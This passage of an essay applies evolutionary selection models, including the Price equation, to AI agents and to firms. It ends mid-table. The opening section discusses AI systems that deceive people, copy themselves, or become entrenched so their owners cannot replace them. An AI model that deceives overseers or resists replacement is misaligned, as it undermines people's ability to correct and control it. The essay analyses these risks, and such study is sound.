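Boudry's essay also appeared in May, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and he condensed it into a commentary for PNAS. He argued there that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered on 2 July, and he responded in turn in *What Does AI Want?*

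They began with the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to environmental harm. They argued that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objected that precaution has downsides too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so here they disagree about how much further regulation should go.

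They also argued that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their "phenotype", meaning how they behave, without understanding what produces the behaviour. Boudry replied that breeders have nearly always worked this way. He is right, but the results have been mixed, and he and Friederich had themselves mentioned potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. Tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but a million uses by customers would produce about ten failures.

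Müller and colleagues added that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this risk worse. If there is such a trade-off, a developer who insists on control will have a less useful product to sell and so will face the kind of pressure Hendrycks described.

They argued that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry thinks the word "deception" is misleading. A moth with a deceptive wing pattern has more offspring because the pattern fools predators, but a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He regards the model's apparent deception as imitation of the human writing it was trained on.

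This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, in which he wrote that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, deception does affect which models have successors. Deception that developers detect would become rarer, as Boudry says, but deception that they miss and customers like could become more common.

Müller and colleagues argued that the threat is near, citing reports of AI systems copying themselves. They did not attribute the copying to evolution, but said that it allows a transition to an ecosystem. They also defended their earlier question about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while AI systems have always been under human control. They replied that they had meant that people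 knew the routes by which new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. The comparison therefore supports caution, but not any particular estimate of how soon AI systems might go feral.

In a letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed a way to measure the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. Regulators would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its memory, code or other components persist in later versions, and whether it has ways to vary them. They would also look for access to resources such as cloud computers and for selection pressures, which in the letter include market performance, rewards and benchmarks. A pricing agent could therefore meet the selection criterion while people still own it and can replace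 it.

### What training selects for

In *The Resource Frame*, an AI Prospects essay revised in January 2026, Eric Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (a model's weights), architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a task. Researchers keep the architectures that learn well and the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. None of these criteria rewards a particular system for continuing to exist.

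Unlike AI systems, animals evolved each of their mental abilities in bodies that had to survive long enough to reproduce, so Drexler thinks it natural that their intelligence serves self-preservation. He also notes that a failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas a poor set of weights still supplies information about how to improve it. Many AI applications now combine dozens of models that engineers call up briefly for particular tasks, so it is hard to say what self such a system would be trying to preserve.

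Drexler concludes that AI development is closer to breeding domestic animals than to evolution in the wild. He fears that it will produce systems that are very good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms, for example, have done harm by holding people's attention, which is what their owners selected them to do. He accepts that AI systems can learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing and that engineers can build systems with lasting goals, but he denies that a drive to survive appears by default.

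Drexler's argument is convincing about ordinary training, but selection continues after training ends. Suppose a developer trains 100 pricing agents for profit, and sellers later try to replace them all. Ten stay in use because they are so entangled with their sellers' accounts that replacing them would cost too much. If developers build the next generation from those ten, they will be selecting agents that are hard to replace, although no training objective rewarded survival. Drexler expects people to deploy systems according to how useful they are. Whether that prevents this kind of selection depends on how easily owners can remove an agent that has stopped being useful.

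### How much freedom competition leaves

Hendrycks and his critics all recognize that people choose which AI systems to copy. The main question is whether a competitive market leaves developers free to choose by their own criteria. If it does, the comparison with breeding is informative, because we can learn something about future systems by asking what developers want. Otherwise, developers' wishes matter little, and we should ask what the market rewards.

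Suppose a seller needs $1 million a year to stay open. A mild pricing agent would bring in $1.3 million and an aggressive one $1.5 million. If the owner dislikes price wars, she can install the mild agent and accept $200,000 less because, as Alchian pointed out, a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible profit. Now suppose her rivals install aggressive agents and use the extra money to expand, until a mild agent would bring her only $900,000. She still decides which agent to install, but she must choose the aggressive one or close. Her first choice was breeding, while the second fits Hendrycks's claim that people nominally in control act on behalf of competitive forces.

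Even a market that leaves firms no freedom would not necessarily produce selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich argue that firms compete to satisfy customers and comply with regulations, and that these criteria can favour the opposite of selfishness. Their best example is aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Both regulation and passengers' avoidance of airlines they consider dangerous helped. Security failures exposed after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich report a similar improvement in nuclear power, despite early predictions that competition would erode its safety standards.

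Passengers have a strong interest in aviation safety because they are on the plane. A seller chooses its pricing agent, but its rivals and their customers may suffer the harm. Competition among developers would then favour agents that, like guard dogs, are docile towards their owner and ruthless towards everyone else. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has many more uses than aircraft or reactors and is harder to understand, so regulators may struggle to specify in advance what they want to prevent.

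The evidence from the AI industry is thin on both sides. Hendrycks can point out that developers moved to less transparent systems because those systems performed better. Boudry cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that models have scored better on tests of alignment (how well they behave as people intend) and that competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. The same market could produce both trends if customers want capable products that behave well in ways they can see. To find out how much freedom developers have, one would need to know how many customers they lose by insisting on a safety property that customers cannot see or do not care about.

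## How deliberate change alters the arithmetic of selection

If owners prefer mild pricing agents and the market rewards aggressive ones, the outcome depends partly on how fast owners replace their agents and how fast the market changes firms' sizes. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two kinds of change. Biologists used it first, but economists have since applied it to firms, according to *The generalized Price equation* (2020).

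### The Price equation

The equation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is some trait of a firm, such as its mark-up, and *w* is the firm's fitness, meaning the factor by which it grows over a period. A bar marks an average over all firms, and Δ marks a change, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the average mark-up and Δ*z* is the change in one firm's mark-up. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is positive if firms with higher mark-ups grow faster, negative if they grow more slowly, and zero if growth and mark-ups are unrelated. E means the average of whatever is in the brackets.

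The term with the covariance, called the selection term, gives the change that would occur if firms grew and shrank but never altered their mark-ups. The other term, called the transmission term, covers changes within firms. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that the transmission term gives more weight to changes in members that contribute more to the later population.

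Suppose two shoe shops each sell $100,000 worth of shoes a year. One has a mark-up of 10 per cent and the other has one of 20 per cent, so the average, weighted by sales, is 15 per cent. Over the next year, sales at the cheaper shop rise to $150,000 and sales at the other fall to $50,000. If neither shop changes its mark-up, the average falls to 12.5 per cent, so the selection term is −2.5 percentage points. Suppose the manager of the cheaper shop also raises its mark-up to 12 per cent. Because her shop now makes three quarters of all sales, the transmission term is +1.5 points, and the average ends at 14 per cent. If the shrinking shop had raised its mark-up by two points instead, the transmission term would have been only +0.5 points.

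The equation therefore still holds when variation is directed. When managers redesign what their firms do, the effect appears in the transmission term, where it can add to selection, cancel it or outweigh it. Biologists can usually ignore this term. As the behavioural scientist Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, DNA copies itself faithfully and mutation is blind, so changes in transmission average out to about zero. But people alter what they learn from others, often in consistent directions. Nettle places Lamarck's theory in the transmission term and thinks Darwin's main insight was that organisms can become well adapted even if that term is zero.

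The equation is true by definition and cannot be used on its own to predict anything. It divides up a change that has already happened, and next year's covariance may be different. A prediction also requires assumptions about how firms will grow and what their designers will do.

### When designers work against the market

Suppose sellers use one of two pricing rules. Rule A is aggressive and rule B is mild. In each period, sellers that use A grow by 10 per cent, while sellers that use B stay the same size. Let *p* be the share of all sales made under rule A, and let *s* = 0.10 be A's advantage. After one period of growth, A's share is

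*p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sp*).

Designers then convert a fraction *u* of A's users to B, perhaps because the owners fear the regulator. This leaves A with a share of

*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*)(1 − *u*)/(1 + *sp*).

A's share stops changing when *p*′ = *p*, which requires (1 + *s*)(1 − *u*) = 1 + *sp*. Solving for *p* gives

*p*\* = 1 − *u*(1 + *s*)/*s*.

If designers convert 5 per cent of A's users to B each period, A's share of sales settles at 45 per cent. At that share, A might have sales of $450 million and B $550 million. Growth raises A's sales to $495 million and the total to $1,045 million. Designers then move 5 per cent of A's sales, or $24.75 million, to B. That leaves A with $470.25 million, which is again 45 per cent of the total.

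At this point the market raises A's share by 2.37 percentage points in every period (a selection term of +0.0237), and designers lower it by the same amount (a transmission term of −0.0237). Someone who looked only at market shares would see no change and might conclude that neither rule had an advantage.

| Share of A's users converted each period | Where A's share settles | Selection term at that point |
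|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | 78% | +1.59 points |
| 5% | 45% | +2.37 points |
| 8% | 12% | +1.04 points |
| 10% | 0% | 0 |

A disappears if designers convert more than *s*/(1 + *s*) of its users each period, or about 9.1 per cent, even though the market favours it in every period. The threshold is below 10 per cent because designers convert users after their sales have grown. If they convert 10 per cent, every $100 of sales under A grows to $110 and then loses $11, which leaves $99.

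Biologists know this result as the balance between mutation and selection. In Frank's version, mutation turns normal genes into harmful ones at a rate *μ*, selection acts against the harmful ones with strength *s*, and their share of the population settles at *μ*/*s*. The same formula gives B's share in the two-rule model if *s* is B's disadvantage relative to A, which is 9.1 per cent. Dividing 0.05 by 0.091 gives 55 per cent. Genes and firms differ mostly in how often they change relative to the strength of selection. In one of Frank's cases, selection is 100,000 times as strong as mutation, so only about one gene in 100,000 is harmful. A manager can redesign a firm far more often than such a gene mutates.

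The timing of redesign also matters, because small changes add up between rounds of growth. If A's users grow by 10 per cent a year and designers convert 1 per cent of them each month, the designers convert about 11 per cent over the year, which is enough to eliminate A.

The biologist George Williams proposed counting a piece of hereditary information as a gene only if selection on it is several or many times as strong as its rate of change. Frank points out that this comparison is difficult because the balance shifts as the population changes. In the two-rule model with 5 per cent conversion, the selection term is 1.6 times as large as the transmission term when A has a tenth of the market, but less than a fifth as large when A has nine tenths. Two economists who studied the same industry in different decades could therefore disagree about which process was stronger, even if *s* and *u*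 had not changed. The values of *s* and *u* are a better guide to where the industry will end up.

### Why a trend does not reveal its cause

Suppose all sellers start with the aggressive rule, A. One seller switches to the mild rule, B, and designers begin converting 5 per cent of A's users to B each period. After about 39 periods, A's share has fallen to half the market. An economist who saw A's share fall for so long might conclude that mild sellers were winning customers from aggressive ones, when the opposite was true.

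Nettle demonstrates the problem with three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each newcomer learns from five singers of the previous generation. The trait is how unpredictable a song is. In the first simulation, singers with simple songs attract more learners, who copy them accurately on average. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random but simplify what they hear. In the third, singers with complicated songs attract more learners because they have more prestige, but the learners forget difficult passages and replace them with easier ones. Songs become simpler in all three simulations, and the graphs look almost identical, although selection favours simple songs only in the first.

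Experiments on people confirm that culture can change without selection. Nettle describes studies in which each participant hears a story and retells it to one other person. Selection is impossible because every version has one successor, yet the stories change in consistent directions. The transmission term can therefore be large, but these experiments cannot show how large it is outside the laboratory, where people also choose whom to listen to.

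Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, argues that a trend is not evidence that people are transforming what they copy either, and looks for ways to tell selection and transformation apart. In his first simulation, each individual has a trait with a value between 0 and 100, and the population starts with an average of 10. Each newcomer copies either the highest value in the previous generation or someone at random, then alters the copied value, either without bias or with an upward tendency. Copying the highest value and altering upwards can each bring the population close to 100, but copying the highest value works faster in larger populations, while upward alteration takes the same time in populations of any size.

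Population size could therefore help identify selection, but only where larger populations contain better variants to copy. It would not help in the two-rule model, where a market of a million sellers has the same two rules as a market of a hundred. Following changes from one generation to the next is a more direct method. Mesoudi cites a study of violins and their ancestors, whose sound holes evolved over several centuries from circles into the modern f-shape. The changes were gradual enough that random errors in workmanship could explain them, so the improvement in sound probably came from makers copying the better instruments.

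### When designers help the market

If A starts with 1 per cent of the market and designers do nothing, growth multiplies the ratio of A's sales to B's by 1.1 each period, so A needs about 48 periods to reach half the market. If designers convert 5 per cent of B's users to A each period in addition to this growth, A needs about 9 periods.

Selection is slow at the start because it depends on how much sellers differ. With two rules, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the market is evenly divided and 0.0099 when A has 1 per cent. But designers can convert B's users however few sellers already use A. In the first period, designers raise A's share by 4.9 percentage points, and selection adds 0.1. Over the first nine periods, designers account for 72 per cent of A's gain. They could bring A to half the market in about 13 periods even if A had no advantage in growth.

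Mesoudi's online tutorials simulate the two processes separately. In *Model 2*, 5 per cent of those without a trait acquire it each generation, regardless of what others do. The trait spreads quickly at first and then more slowly, and nearly everyone has it after about 100 generations. In *Model 3*, people can acquire a trait only by meeting someone who has it, with a 10 per cent chance of acquiring it when they do. The trait spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve.

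Sociologists have found that many new products and practices spread along S-shaped curves, and some researchers take this as evidence of selection. *Model 3* cites postage stamps, which 37 countries adopted over a short period, probably by watching their neighbours. But the tutorial notes that individual learning sometimes produces S-shaped curves too. A few quick managers might work out rule A by themselves, most might take longer, and a few might take longer still. A's share would then follow an S-shaped curve even if nobody copied anyone and no firm grew.

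### When everyone switches at once

If every designer converts to B in the same period, A's share drops from 45 per cent to zero. In that period, the selection term is still +0.0237, but the transmission term is −0.4737. From then on, both terms are zero. A would still grow 10 per cent faster than B if anyone used it, but there is no variation left for selection to act on.

The same thing happens if everyone switches to A. In *Foresight in cultural evolution*, Mesoudi (2007) accepts that if people had near-perfect foresight, selection would have nothing to select, and we could understand culture just by knowing people's plans and goals. He argues that critics of evolutionary theories of culture confuse foresight with clairvoyance. A manager who can guess what will happen is still sometimes wrong, and her mistakes leave variation for selection to act on. Mesoudi proposes simulating agents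 that range from completely blind to clairvoyant and comparing the results with historical, sociological or archaeological data.

Sellers can also end up with the same pricing rule without foresight. If they all rent their pricing agents from one software company, a single update can change every agent overnight, whether or not the update is an improvement. If the new agents lose money, the whole industry may shrink, but its mix of rules will stay the same. Selection can resume once someone tries a different rule. If that seller starts with 1 per cent of the market and its rule has A's advantage, it needs 48 periods to reach half, unless others notice its success and copy it.

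Undirected changes can supply this variation. If engineers' changes make agents milder as often as they make them more aggressive, the average doesn't move and the transmission term is zero. But the agents now differ more, so selection can shift the average more in the next period. Even copying can preserve variation if people make errors. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, describe a model by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson in which each learner adopts the average of two people's behaviour, with some error. Averaging alone would halve the variance in each generation until everyone behaved the same way, but errors replenish it, so the variance in behaviour settles at the variance of the errors.

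### Guided variation and strong attractors

In their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson used the name "guided variation" for a process in which people copy others without favouring anyone, improve what they have copied through their own experience, and pass on the improved version. As Mesoudi summarizes their models, the population converges on whatever individual learning favours, without any selection. In the two-rule model, this corresponds to setting *s* to zero and letting designers convert B's users to A. Any steady rate of conversion, however low, eventually gives A nearly the whole market.

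*Culture without copying or selection* uses "guided variation" only for learning that leads to greater success, and "convergent transformation" for changes that tend in some direction for any reason. "Guided variation" therefore does not fit designers who convert sellers from A to B. An owner who switches to mild agents because she dislikes price wars is transforming her firm but not guiding it towards faster growth. Both kinds of change enter the arithmetic in the same way, apart from the sign.

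Mesoudi's second simulation sets the two processes against each other. It has one easy practice that brings no benefit (his example is bloodletting) and three lines of harder but more useful practices, such as herbal medicine and surgery. Each line has five levels, which people must learn in order. They tend to slip back towards the easy practice, but they also copy whoever has the most useful one. The population consists of three groups of ten.

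When Mesoudi turned off selective copying, every group ended up with the easy practice. When he turned off the tendency to slip back, each group reached the top of a line, usually a different line for each group, and adding a little migration brought them all to the best one. With both processes running, useful practices accumulated for a while and then collapsed back to the easy one. The two-rule model instead settles at a constant mix. The difference is probably partly because Mesoudi's groups are so small that an advanced practice can vanish by chance, and people then have to relearn it level by level.

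Weak selection can still prevail when transformation is strong. Henrich and Boyd (2002) modelled people who reshape everything they learn towards one of several forms that come naturally to them, and McElreath and Henrich report that even weak selection eventually decides the outcome. Suppose managers like round numbers, so a shop with a mark-up of 12 per cent soon moves to 10, and one with 18 per cent moves to 20. The shops quickly form two groups. Managers then have no reason to move between 10 and 20 per cent, so if shops with the lower mark-up grow even slightly faster, they gradually take over.

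In the two-rule model, redesign outweighs selection because designers move sellers from one rule to the other. If they only refined each seller's existing rule, the 10 per cent advantage would decide the outcome, however much work they did. Whether redesign outweighs selection therefore depends on which rules the redesigned firms end up using, as well as how often designers change them.

### What counts as selection

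The division between the two terms depends on what one counts as a member of the population. Suppose a retail chain closes its mild branches and expands its aggressive ones. This is selection if the members are branches, but if they are chains, it is a change within one member and belongs in the transmission term. Frank shows that biologists can divide change this way at every level. For example, selection among the genes in an organism can alter what the organism passes on.

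Imitation raises the same difficulty. When a seller with rule B copies a rival's rule A, rule A gains a copy, but the seller also changes its behaviour. *Model 3* counts this as selection among rules, and its equation is almost the same as the one for unequal growth. Someone tracking firms would instead put the change in the transmission term. Morin, in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, admits that this problem affects his own study of portraits, whose subjects increasingly looked straight at the viewer. If one counts portraits, the trend looks like selection, because painters may have copied the successful ones. It looks like transformation if one counts painters, since each may have altered the style he learned.

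The transmission term therefore combines the effects of deliberate design with those of clerks' mistakes, forgotten procedures and selection inside firms. Researchers' names for it can be misleading. *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* calls it the "innovation effect", while *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to the rules of online communities, calls it "stochastic forces". Under the second name, a rule that moderators rewrote after a month of debate would count as a random change.

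In a footnote, Mesoudi adds that changes in the environment can also affect the transmission term. If the trait is a firm's profit rather than its pricing rule, a rise in leather prices lowers profit in every shoe shop even though nobody has redesigned anything. Studies that divide an industry's productivity growth into similar terms have to allow for this.

Nettle has a more basic doubt about whether the equation suits culture. To calculate fitness, one must know who influenced whom, and influence must run in one direction. If two engineers at different firms keep revising each other's pricing rules, neither rule is the ancestor of the other. This is less of a problem for the two-rule model, because each seller continues from one period to the next. It would be a serious problem for a study trying to trace a rule through dozens of firms that had all borrowed from one another.

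### What the two-rule model leaves out

The model keeps A's advantage constant, but aggressive pricing may pay only while most rivals are mild. Suppose the advantage falls steadily from 10 per cent when hardly anyone uses A to nothing when A has half the market. Without any redesign, A would stop at 50 per cent. If designers moved 5 per cent of its users away from A each period, it would settle at about 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under a constant advantage. Rivals could also respond by changing their own rules, which would alter the advantage in ways a fixed *s* cannot represent.

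The rate of redesign is also constant, but real designers may react to what they see. If owners notice that aggressive sellers are growing faster, they may stop converting their own agents, and A will spread. Owners may also follow a brief fashion. If A has 90 per cent of the market and designers convert half its users at once, its share falls to 45 per cent. If designers then leave the sellers alone, A regains its lost share in about 25 periods.

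Finally, the model assumes that redesign costs nothing. In practice, a seller that changes its rule may have to retrain its staff and may lose customers who liked the old prices. If each converted seller lost a fifth of its sales, A would settle at about 51 per cent instead of 45, because the sellers that switched from A to B would bring less business with them.

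## Whether firms keep their behaviour long enough to be selected

In the two-rule model, a seller that prices aggressively this year does the same next year unless a designer converts it. Friedman's claim that the firms that survive selection behave like profit maximizers also requires firms to keep their behaviour over time. In the 1960s Sidney Winter objected that Friedman had given no reason to expect that they would.

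### Winter's objection

Friedman had treated habit and chance alike, as ways a firm might happen to behave like a maximizer. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the two have different consequences. A firm with a profitable habit will repeat it next year on a larger scale. A firm that hits on the right price by chance will also have more money next year, but it is no more likely than its rivals to hit on the right price again.

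Suppose some shoe shops use a 10 per cent mark-up and others use 20 per cent, and each group starts with half of all sales. Sales at the shops with the lower mark-up grow by 10 per cent a year, while sales at the others stay the same. If no shop ever changes its mark-up, the shops with the lower one account for 87 per cent of sales after 20 years.

Now suppose every manager tosses a coin each New Year to choose a mark-up. Growth raises the lower mark-up's share to 52.4 per cent during the first year, and the next coin tosses return it to about 50. This repeats every year. After 20 years some shops are more than three times as large as others because they had the lower mark-up more often, but a large shop is no more likely than a small one to choose it next time.

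Between these extremes, the result depends on how many managers toss the coin each year.

| Managers who toss the coin each year | Long-run share of the lower mark-up |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 52% |
| All | 50% |

The coin tosses are equally likely to produce either mark-up, but they can cancel nearly all of selection's effect. A few undirected changes help selection by supplying variety, but frequent changes undo its effects before they can accumulate.

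Selection also requires profitable firms to expand. If the owner of a well-run shop spends all the profit on her house, the shop keeps its good mark-up but never takes business from its competitors.

Changing conditions also make the selection argument harder to defend. A shop that always charges $44 for a pair of shoes may do as well as any maximizer while each pair costs it $40. If leather becomes more expensive, a maximizer would raise its price, but this shop would not. Economists use Friedman's hypothesis mainly to predict how firms respond to such changes. To support those predictions, selection would have to favour good ways of responding, and it can do so only after firms have faced the change.

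Hodgson (1994) explains in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter tried to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximizers. In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, Winter (1971) describes an industry like those he later modelled with Nelson, in which most firms look for a new rule only when their profits are unsatisfactory. A few firms, the "innovating remnant" of the title, keep trying new rules. Winter proved that such an industry can reach the outcome that standard theory predicts even though its firms do not maximize, but he had to assume the persistence that Friedman took for granted.

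### Routines and inertia

Nelson and Winter used the concept of routines to explain why firms' behaviour persists. Much of what a firm knows how to do exists only in the practised habits of its staff, who rely on one another to do what is expected. A manager who changes one routine may disrupt several others, so firms tend to leave routines alone.

A lasting routine can still produce behaviour that changes all the time. A seller might retrain its pricing agent every Monday on the previous week's sales, and keep doing so for years. Selection could then favour sellers whose retraining works well, even though their prices never settle. But the market responds to this month's results, which may reveal little about how good the method is.

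Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, study this difficulty with a simulation. Each firm makes a set of decisions that affect one another, so a change that would help by itself may make something else worse. The firm looks for improvements using a fixed search strategy. Partway through, the market removes firms based on their current performance, and Levinthal and Posen check whether the survivors are the firms that would have done best later. They first simulate firms that search blindly, then run four other sets of simulations with different kinds of trial and error.

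Selection was more accurate among firms whose search strategies kept their performance steady. Where performance fluctuated, the market often removed firms that would have become excellent. Firms with worse long-run performance could dominate the survivors because their results varied less. Levinthal and Posen compare the problem to judging people in childhood, when a slow developer may look weaker than someone she will later surpass.

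The way designers search therefore affects how reliably markets can select the better firms. An engineer who tests pricing agents in a simulator can discard the worst ones before any customer sees them, which should make her firm's results steadier and more predictive of its future performance. An engineer who tries every idea on real customers may have an equally good method in the long run, but her firm could close during a bad month.

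The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman made a stronger claim for selection in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that customers, investors and staff favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. An organization can do this only if it works in much the same way from one day to the next, which also makes it slow to change. Reorganizing makes it less reliable and more likely to fail. Selection therefore favours organizations with a lot of inertia, and industries change mainly because new organizations replace old ones.

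Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *The evolution of inertia*. In a population closed to newcomers, the median level of inertia rises over time. Selection for inertia is stronger where an organization's parts are intricately connected and its members cannot easily see the connections. Managers also find it hard to foresee what a reorganization will do under these conditions. But real industries have newcomers, and a steady supply of flexible ones could keep the median from rising.

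Hannan and Freeman's argument about inertia concerns an organization's core features, such as its goals and basic technology. A shop may need years to turn itself into an online seller, but it can change its mark-up in an afternoon. Inertia therefore makes selection arguments more plausible when they are about kinds of business than when they are about prices.

### What selection does when rules never change

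Friedman's conclusion might not hold even if firms never changed their behaviour. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, give every firm a fixed rule for turning money into goods. In their model, nothing is random, production takes one period, and a firm that doubles its inputs doubles its output. Each firm has one owner, who can invest only in that firm, and the firm can buy inputs only with the money from past sales that its owner leaves in it.

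Under these assumptions, a maximizer drives out a firm that has the same technology but keeps earning a clearly lower return, as long as their owners are equally patient. Patience matters because a less profitable firm can outgrow a maximizer if its owner reinvests more. A firm that is the only maker of some good survives whatever rule it follows, because the price of the good rises without limit as the firm shrinks.

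This supports Friedman's claim that competition removes firms that fail to maximize. But Blume and Easley also find that the industry often does not end up where standard theory predicts. In one of their examples, two firms use the same material to make two goods, which we can call shoes and laces. One firm makes mostly shoes and the other mostly laces. Buyers want the two goods in fairly fixed proportions. With one of Blume and Easley's settings for buyers' tastes, the shoemaker has 53 per cent of the industry's money in the efficient outcome.

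If the shoemaker starts with 60 per cent instead, it makes too many shoes and their price collapses, so its share falls to 40 per cent. Shoes are then scarce and expensive, so its share jumps to 81 per cent before dropping to 33. The industry never settles, even though both firms maximize profit and neither changes its rule.

With four firms, efficient producers can disappear altogether.

| Firm | Shoes per unit of material | Laces per unit of material |
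|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Together, firms 1 and 2 could outproduce either firm 3 or firm 4. If they divided a unit of material 89 to 11, for example, they would make as many shoes as firm 3 and 0.19 units of laces instead of 0.15. Yet if buyers insist strongly enough on having both goods, only firms 3 and 4 survive, because they make a more even mix and so swings in prices hurt them less. If firms 1 and 2 merged, a single owner could divide the money properly between them, and the merged firm would drive out firms 3 and 4.

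Here firms keep their rules, but the rules do not stay profitable. Nelson and Winter had noticed this possibility without modelling a whole economy. Their model kept prices fixed and gave all firms the same technology, so one rule was always the best. According to Blume and Easley, Koopmans had argued more broadly in 1957 that economists who believe in profit maximization because of selection should model the selection itself.

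Blume and Easley conclude that Friedman's argument works even less well with capital markets than without them, even though investors can move money to firms that are about to do well. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund an inefficient firm, so there are none for selection to remove. If some forecast badly, an inefficient firm's fate depends on whether its backers keep their money. In one example, one investor's forecasts would be right if everybody shared them, while another investor always puts an eighth of his savings into an inferior technology. The first ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with about 99.94 per cent of it, although he would do better if he divided his money differently.

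In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) study profit-maximizing firms that are ruined by random losses, which Blume and Easley leave out. A firm in the model closes when it runs out of cash. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected discounted value of all the owner's withdrawals, and they assume that leaving more cash in the firm eventually stops being worthwhile.

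The most profitable policy is to withdraw nothing until the cash reaches a certain level, and then to withdraw everything above it. Because the reserve can never grow beyond that level, a long enough run of losses is certain to exhaust it eventually. By contrast, a firm that steadily pays out less than its average earnings has some chance of lasting for ever. If it earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out *w* and starts with cash *y*, that chance is

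1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

Suppose a shop earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and has $300,000 in cash. Its chance of lasting forever is 45 per cent if it pays its owner $60,000 a year, 78 per cent if it pays her nothing, and zero if it follows the most profitable policy.

But a maximizing owner's shop can take a long time to fail. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, she would let the cash build up to about $840,000, and her shop would last 99 years on average. After 20 years, more than two thirds of such shops would still be open, compared with about half of those that paid out $60,000 a year from the start. So maximizers are at a disadvantage only over periods much longer than most markets stay the same.

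Investors might still fund firms that fail to maximize. If the most productive firms are scarce, they can pay investors the going rate and still have money left for a larger reserve. Dutta and Radner find that investors would fund only maximizers if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. A seller can copy a rival's pricing agent quickly if it has the weights, but it cannot copy the rival's warehouses or customer loyalty.

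Market power weakens the link between profit and survival in another way. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm may outlast maximizers by giving up some profit if doing so reduces their profits even more. Suppose two sellers with mild agents earn $1.2 million each. One installs an aggressive agent, and its profit falls to $1 million while its rival's falls to $600,000. If each needs $800,000 to stay open, only the seller with the aggressive agent survives.

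### Splitting an industry's productivity growth

Records of individual businesses give some idea of what selection has done in practice. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) reviews studies that follow thousands of plants, mostly in manufacturing. Plants in the same industry differ widely in productivity, and those near the top tend to stay there. Less productive plants are more likely to close, even among plants of the same size and age. So something about plants lasts long enough for selection to act on it, although we can't tell from productivity figures what it is.

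Productivity growth is less persistent than productivity levels. Plants that improve unusually fast in one period often fall back in the next, as one would expect if part of the improvement was luck.

To measure how much selection contributes, economists usually begin with an industry's average productivity,

*P* = Σ *s* *p*,

where *p* is the productivity of one plant and *s* is its share of the industry's output or labour. They then divide the change in *P* into parts, much as the Price equation does:

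- change within plants, weighted by their starting shares
- shifts of share between plants that were above and below the average
- a cross term, which is positive when plants that improve also gain share
- the effect of plants that open or close

Suppose shops A and B each employ half the industry's labour. A sells 10 pairs of shoes per hour of labour and B sells 20, so the average is 15. A year later, A sells 12 pairs an hour and has 40 per cent of the labour, while B sells 21 and has 60 per cent. The average has risen to 17.4.

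Change within the shops contributes 1.5, which is half of A's gain of 2 plus half of B's gain of 1. The shift of a tenth of the labour from A, which was 5 pairs below the average, to B, which was 5 pairs above it, contributes another 1.0. The cross term is −0.1 because A improved more than B but lost share.

Now suppose A closed instead, and a new shop, C, took over its 40 per cent share and sold 18 pairs an hour. The average would rise to 19.8, mostly because A had closed.

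| Source of change, in pairs per hour | A and B stay open | C replaces A |
|---|---|---|
| Within shops | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Shifts of share | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Cross term | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Opening | 0 | +1.2 |
| Closing | 0 | +2.5 |
| Total | +2.4 | +4.8 |

Foster and colleagues applied this method to US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. They used multifactor productivity, which compares output with all inputs combined and rose by about 10 per cent over the decade. They also tried a second method, which uses the average of each plant's starting and final shares and has no separate cross term.

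| Method | Within plants | Shifts of share | Cross term | Openings and closures |
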